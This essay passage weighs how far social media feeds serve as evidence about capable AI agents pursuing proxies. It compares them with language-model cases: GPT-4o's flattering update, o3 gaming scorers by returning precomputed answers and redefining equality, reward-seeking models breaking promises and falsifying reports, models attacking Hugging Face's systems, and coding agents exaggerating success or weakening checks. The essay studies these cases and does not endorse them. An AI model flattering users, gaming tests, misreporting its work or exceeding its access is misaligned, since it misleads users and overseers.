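A change in someone's tastes or opinions doesn't by itself show that a feed steered them toward being easier to predict. People change their minds because of friends, elections and getting older. Feeds can also influence people as a by-product of optimizing for the next click, which could explain the lasting changes in which accounts X's users followed. Better predictions don't prove steering either, because a recommender collects more data about its users the longer they stay, and because unpredictable users may leave.

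A lack of polarization doesn't rule out steering either, because a recommender could make someone more predictable by turning them into a devoted football fan. YouTube's recommendations did not become more extreme as people followed them further, which is evidence against steering toward extremes there but not against steering toward interests like football. Russell's premise that people with extreme views click more predictably also needs a separate test. A platform could compare its prediction errors for users with moderate and extreme views.

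Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a definition that separates steering from ordinary influence. Under it, a recommender exploits its power over users if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later tastes. Nobody can observe that hypothetical case, but a platform could approximate it by training two versions of a recommender on the same data, rewarding only one for later engagement, and randomly assigning users to them.

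The following results would support Russell's claim. The long-horizon version would regularly pass over posts that were more likely to get an immediate click. Its users' tastes would shift more than the other group's, which the researchers would measure by asking everyone, including people who had quit, to rate the same set of posts before and after. A separate model with equal data on both groups would predict the long-horizon group more accurately, and that group's engagement would rise because it was easier to predict. If the researchers then stopped rewarding the recommender for engagement that came from changed tastes, it would stop giving up immediate clicks.

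The *RecoMind* test already had much of this design, but its published results cover what people did on the platform, so they can't show whether users' tastes changed.

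## How much should the example move a view about capable AI agents?

Nobody has shown that a deployed feed learned to change its users' tastes so that it could predict them better. People still cite feeds in arguments about AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The worry is that a capable agent will pursue a proxy, such as a test score or a user's approval, while sacrificing what people wanted from it. AI safety researchers have disagreed for years about how much we can learn about such agents from feeds.

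### The argument over fixing recommenders

In their 2019 essay, Vendrov and Nixon argued that work on recommenders would also help with far more capable systems, because both kinds of system have to learn what people value from imperfect feedback and withstand manipulation. Facebook's and Google's rankings face constant attacks from intelligence agencies and from companies that game search results, and Vendrov and Nixon considered this the best available test of robustness. Researchers could also see quickly which ideas worked, since so many people use recommenders every day. These arguments hold even if feeds have not polarized anyone, so they could later concede that the evidence of harm was weak and keep their conclusion.

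They also listed ways the work could backfire. The ability to reduce anger through a feed can also be used to increase it. If people came to see their feeds as empathetic and reliable, they might hand more decisions to AI, and methods that had worked on recommenders might then fail on more capable systems.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed both the harm and the spillover in 2021. He had read the most popular arguments that recommenders cause addiction and filter bubbles, and found them unconvincing, partly because many of the supposed problems seemed older than recommenders. He cited, for example, a podcast interview with Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies, in which the interviewer suggested that WhatsApp served as a control group because it had no recommender and bad things happened there too. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, as if this supported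 his case rather than weakened it.

Shah thought nobody knew whether feeds were harmful. He wrote that armchair theories about billions of different people do only slightly better than "a monkey throwing darts", so even mediocre data should override them. He also doubted that well-meant fixes would help, because users who could tell a feed in plain language what they wanted might ask for examples of how terrible the other side is. The feed that researchers later simulated from Twitter users' stated preferences gave this concern some support, because it removed tweets by political opponents but kept attacks on them.

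As for the spillover, Shah thought that people worried about advanced AI should work on it directly. He thought the core problem was systems that act deliberately and make plans in new situations, and that recommenders don't do this. One of the essay's authors replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can carry out new and complex sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah answered that most such systems are better described as repeating what has worked before, with possible exceptions such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

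Companies have since described recommenders that use reinforcement learning, but these don't settle the dispute, because a system that increases viewing over a whole session may have learned either a plan or a habit. The dispute has become less important because agents built from language models now make plans in unfamiliar situations, so anyone who accepts Shah's criterion can study systems that meet it.

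### What people have said since

Russell thinks social media feeds already cause the kind of harm he warns about. *'Yeah, we're spooked'* (Davis, 2021) reports Russell's view that a machine could be dangerous without surpassing humans at everything, and that this was "unfolding now" on social media. getAbstract's summary of an interview with Russell presents social media as his clearest proof that misaligned AI is already causing harm. The summary gives clickbait as its first example and then discusses software that reshapes its environment, but the evidence for the first is much better than for the second.

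Before the large experiments appeared, papers on alignment could mention polarization as if it were an established effect. Carvalho's *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022) lists polarization with addiction and fake news among the results of optimizing for engagement. Lamerton's *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*, which cites research from 2023, calls the evidence inconclusive. Lamerton suggests that the effect may never have been large, or that companies may have reduced it, but still describes engagement as a proxy for what people prefer.

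In a June 2025 essay on superintelligence, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called feeds "an example of misaligned AI" because they keep people scrolling against their own long-term preferences. Null results on polarization don't weaken this claim, because it isn't about polarization. But it goes further than the evidence, since Twitter's users wanted the tweets in their ranked feeds slightly more than those in a chronological feed.

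Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, thought that Altman's example gave the wrong impression. He was most concerned that developers would be unable to align a superintelligence with any goal, short-term or long-term. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the exchange in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), found feeds a helpful example of what "aligned" means, but added that they are clearly aligned to the companies that run them. In his view, everyone knows how to make a feed serve its users better and why companies don't. None of the three mentioned the experiments on polarization.

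Mowshowitz's point limits what feeds can show about capable agents. When Facebook decided that reshares were doing harm, its engineers gave reshares less weight in the ranking, and the software did not resist. Feeds are therefore decent evidence about what companies choose to optimize, but much weaker evidence about whether people could correct a capable agent that was pursuing the wrong thing.

### An illustration and a piece of evidence

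An illustration only has to make an idea clear. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then found that he could not eat. The story never happened, but it shows what is wrong with a badly chosen objective. A social media feed shows the same problem, and it is a product most readers have used, with a formula that fits on one line. It would still be as good an illustration if every experiment had found that feeds have no effect on hostility.

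Large harm from social media feeds would be evidence that capable AI agents pursue proxies at the expense of the goals they stand for only if such harm were more likely in a world where agents do this than in one where they don't. One reason to think it would be is that the designers of both feeds and agents optimize what they can measure. If measurable stand-ins usually fail badly, they should fail in both kinds of system.

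Whether feeds polarize people depends partly on how firmly people hold their attitudes, what they watch on television and what their friends post, none of which has anything to do with agents. Agents could also go wrong through deliberate planning even if no feed ever did. So large harm from feeds should be only somewhat more likely in a world where agents go wrong than in one where they don't.

### How far the example could move someone

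Some invented numbers show what this implies. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that capable agents will pursue proxies at their target's expense. They also think that feeds would do large harm with probability 0.3 if this is true and 0.2 if it is not. If they became certain that feeds do large harm, Bayes' rule would raise their estimate for agents to

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 60%

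If they became certain that the harm is small, their estimate would fall to

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 47%

Most people who know the research are not certain whether feeds do large harm. Someone who gives large harm a 40% chance should take a weighted average of the two results, 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 47%, or 52%. This assumes that what they learned about feeds doesn't affect their view of agents in any other way.

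A 40% chance of large harm raises the estimate because the starting assumptions implied only a 25% chance, halfway between 0.2 and 0.3. If the experiments had instead lowered the chance of large harm to 10%, the estimate for agents would be 48%. A reader could study years of research on feeds, change their mind considerably about the harm, and still move by only a few points on agents.

Other assumptions give other answers. Each row of this table also starts at 50%.

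| Chance of large feed harm if agents pursue proxies | Chance if they don't | Estimate if large harm is certain | Estimate if small harm is certain | Estimate at a 40% chance of large harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% | 47% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 42% |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 75% | 49% | 59% |

The row with 0.9 and 0.1 describes someone who regards feeds as almost a trial run for capable agents. Proof of large harm would nearly convince them, and proof of small harm should reassure them just as much. In the last row, large harm would be surprising either way, so it would be informative if found, but its absence would mean very little.

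The two possible updated estimates, weighted by how likely each result seemed beforehand, always average to the starting estimate. In the original example, 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 47% comes to about 50%. Someone who would count large harm as support for their view therefore can't treat small harm as irrelevant, unless they were already almost sure the harm would be small. Likewise, if the weak-optimization defence makes small harm uninformative about agents, large harm would also have given little support to the worry about them.

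### What a disputed example costs

A doubtful example can make readers doubt a sound argument. Shah wrote that he didn't trust the sources for the harms in Vendrov and Nixon's essay and suspected that Vendrov and Nixon had not checked them. A reader who first meets the case for AI risk through the claim that feeds have polarized democracies might later learn from Fortune (2023) that showing Facebook users less content from like-minded accounts had no significant effect on polarization. Most readers can't check claims about future agents, so they may judge the whole case by the part they can check. That is partly reasonable, since a writer who is careless about feeds may be careless about agents too.

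The example can also falsely reassure people. Someone who thinks of feeds as misaligned AI, and then hears that they did little harm, may conclude that misaligned AI is a minor problem that companies can fix. Vendrov and Nixon feared that successful work on recommenders would create false confidence, and small effects in experiments could do the same. The reassuring inference is as weak as the alarming one, because both rely on the same loose connection between feeds and agents.

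Dropping feeds from the argument would discard the evidence that engagement can depart from what users say they want, which is more solid than the evidence on polarization. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a departure has probability 0.8 if capable agents will pursue proxies and 0.6 if they won't. Someone who is 85% sure that the departure occurs would move from 50% to 54% confidence that capable agents will pursue proxies. That is slightly higher than the 52% above because they can be surer of the departure than of large harm, even though large harm would discriminate better between the two possibilities.

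A writer can keep most of the example's value by claiming only that, in 2023, Twitter's ranking showed people angrier political tweets than a chronological feed did, and that people wanted those tweets slightly less. A sceptical reader can verify this.

### A chatbot trained on approval

When Russell published his book in 2019, feeds were among the few widely used AI systems whose proxies anyone could discuss. Language models now provide more direct evidence. The case most like a feed is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

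Developers train a chatbot partly by rating its answers and making highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the rating combines several signals with different weights, much as a feed's score does. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

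OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company went with the test and trial results and finished releasing the update on April 25. Two days later it could see that something was wrong, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Critics of engagement ranking have asked platforms to make the same change.

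By OpenAI's own account, this is a clear case of a proxy departing from its target. The target was an assistant that serves its users, and thumbs-up clicks are a reasonable sign of that until a model is trained too heavily to get them. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, and it did not publish an estimate of how much the clicks contributed or measure how many people the model harmed. The failure also required no planning by the model, so it is evidence about approval as a proxy more than about what a capable agent would do.

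### Models that know they are cheating

Reward hacking, or gaming the objective, is closer to the worry about agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 programming and research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program whose output a scoring program would compare with the correct answer. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the scorer had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing so that its program appeared almost infinitely fast. In another task, it changed the meaning of "equals" so that any answer would match the correct one.

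The rate of cheating varied widely between sets of tasks. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set. On a second set, where the model could see the whole scoring function, it cheated more than 43 times as often, and on one task it eventually cheated in every run.

Older examples of reward hacking usually involved software with no representation of what its designers wanted, such as a program that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race. A feed similarly has no representation of what users would value on reflection. But o3 could tell that its plan was not what the user intended. After it had planned the trick with the precomputed answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

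Telling it not to cheat made little difference. METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the code will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

Each row has only 20 runs, so the differences between rows could easily be chance, but most runs in every row involved a plan to cheat. Facebook's engineers could change their feed by changing a weight, whereas METR could not reliably change o3's behaviour by asking. This comparison somewhat overstates how much easier feeds are to correct, because changing a weight alters what the software optimizes and an instruction does not. OpenAI could retrain o3, but METR warns that punishing detectable cheating might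 teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to see.

These results are also limited as evidence. METR considered the cheating relatively benign because o3 described its tricks openly and they were easy to spot. The model might also have treated some tasks as puzzles in which unusual solutions were welcome. It received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, so the explanation that it learned to cheat in training is only a plausible inference.

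### More training, more attention to the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested that inference more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model seek what its grader rewards rather than what its developers or users want. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. When it rewards what developers and users want, the two aims produce the same behaviour, so the researchers had to separate them.

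1. They took saved copies of o3 from different stages of one training run, which had aimed at capability and included no safety training.
2. They trained one version of each copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. Another version read documents with these preferences swapped.
3. They gave every version a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it.
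4. They compared how often the two versions of each copy broke the promise. The more the answer depended on what the grader supposedly wanted, the more the model was seeking reward.

They used documents because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
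|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The team also invented preferences about trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and ran 14 tests at four stages of training. As training went on, the models on average sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed comparatively little when two authorities other than the grader disagreed, so the later models had not simply become more obedient to anyone they had read about.

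Højmark and colleagues compared versions of o3 with different amounts of training, and studies of feeds have lacked this kind of comparison between strengths of optimization. But the increase they found was in attention to the grader, not in damage in the world. They also note that they studied a single training run, mostly with short and simple tasks. On two of their four main coding tests, the increase was smaller or uncertain. The public never used these versions of o3.

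It is also unclear whether more capable models generally cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews the research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Two of the studies it covers found that more capable models mostly cheat more, though each found an exception in one company's models. Another found that more capable models cheat less. Rogero is more confident that the cheating has become more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to find the answers to tests they were taking. About a year earlier, METR had described reward hacking as relatively benign.

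### How the two kinds of evidence compare

The language-model results are more informative because they come from early versions of the systems people worry about. Developers train these models by similar methods, and the models already plan, use tools and distinguish a high score from what someone wanted. Their failures are also easier to establish. Reading the code o3 wrote is enough to see that it copied the answer, whereas finding out whether a feed made people more hostile requires a randomized experiment with thousands of volunteers.

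In the invented example, suppose results like METR's and Højmark's have a probability of 0.9 if capable agents will pursue proxies at the target's expense and 0.3 if they won't. Those results would then raise the estimate that they will from 50% to 75%. Someone who expects developers to fix today's cheating might put the second probability at 0.6, in which case the estimate would rise only to 60%. Both changes are large compared with most that the evidence on feeds could justify.

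The evidence from feeds would then matter even less. Under the original assumptions of 0.3 and 0.2, an estimate of 75% would rise to 82% if we were certain that feeds do large harm, and fall to 72% if we were certain that they do small harm. Nobody is close to certain of large harm, so the realistic change is one or two percentage points.

### What feeds still add

Feeds have been in use far longer than AI agents, and by more people than any laboratory test could include. Vendrov and Nixon estimated in 2019 that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, equivalent to 100 million people using them around the clock. They guessed that better-aligned recommenders would improve this time by 1%, which would be worth a million years of healthy life each year. They had no data to support the 1%, but with so many hours involved, an improvement too small for most users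 to notice could still be worth making.

Years of use also reveal reactions that a short test of a model cannot, such as page owners learning what the ranking rewards. People will adapt in similar ways to agents that negotiate, advertise or choose what to buy. A test in which one model works alone on a programming task does not measure this adaptation.

Evidence is also starting to come from ordinary use of language models. Rogero describes a study in which Transluce, an AI research organization, examined real sessions of people using coding agents. Transluce found that the agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and it classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. But these records show what the agents did for their users, not slower effects on anyone else.

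Feeds remain the best-studied case of how hard such effects are to measure. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because anyone could see it in the model's answers, but a change in how millions of people feel about their political opponents does not appear in any single post or recommendation. Even with Meta's cooperation, researchers were still publishing results from the 2020 election experiments more than five years after the vote.
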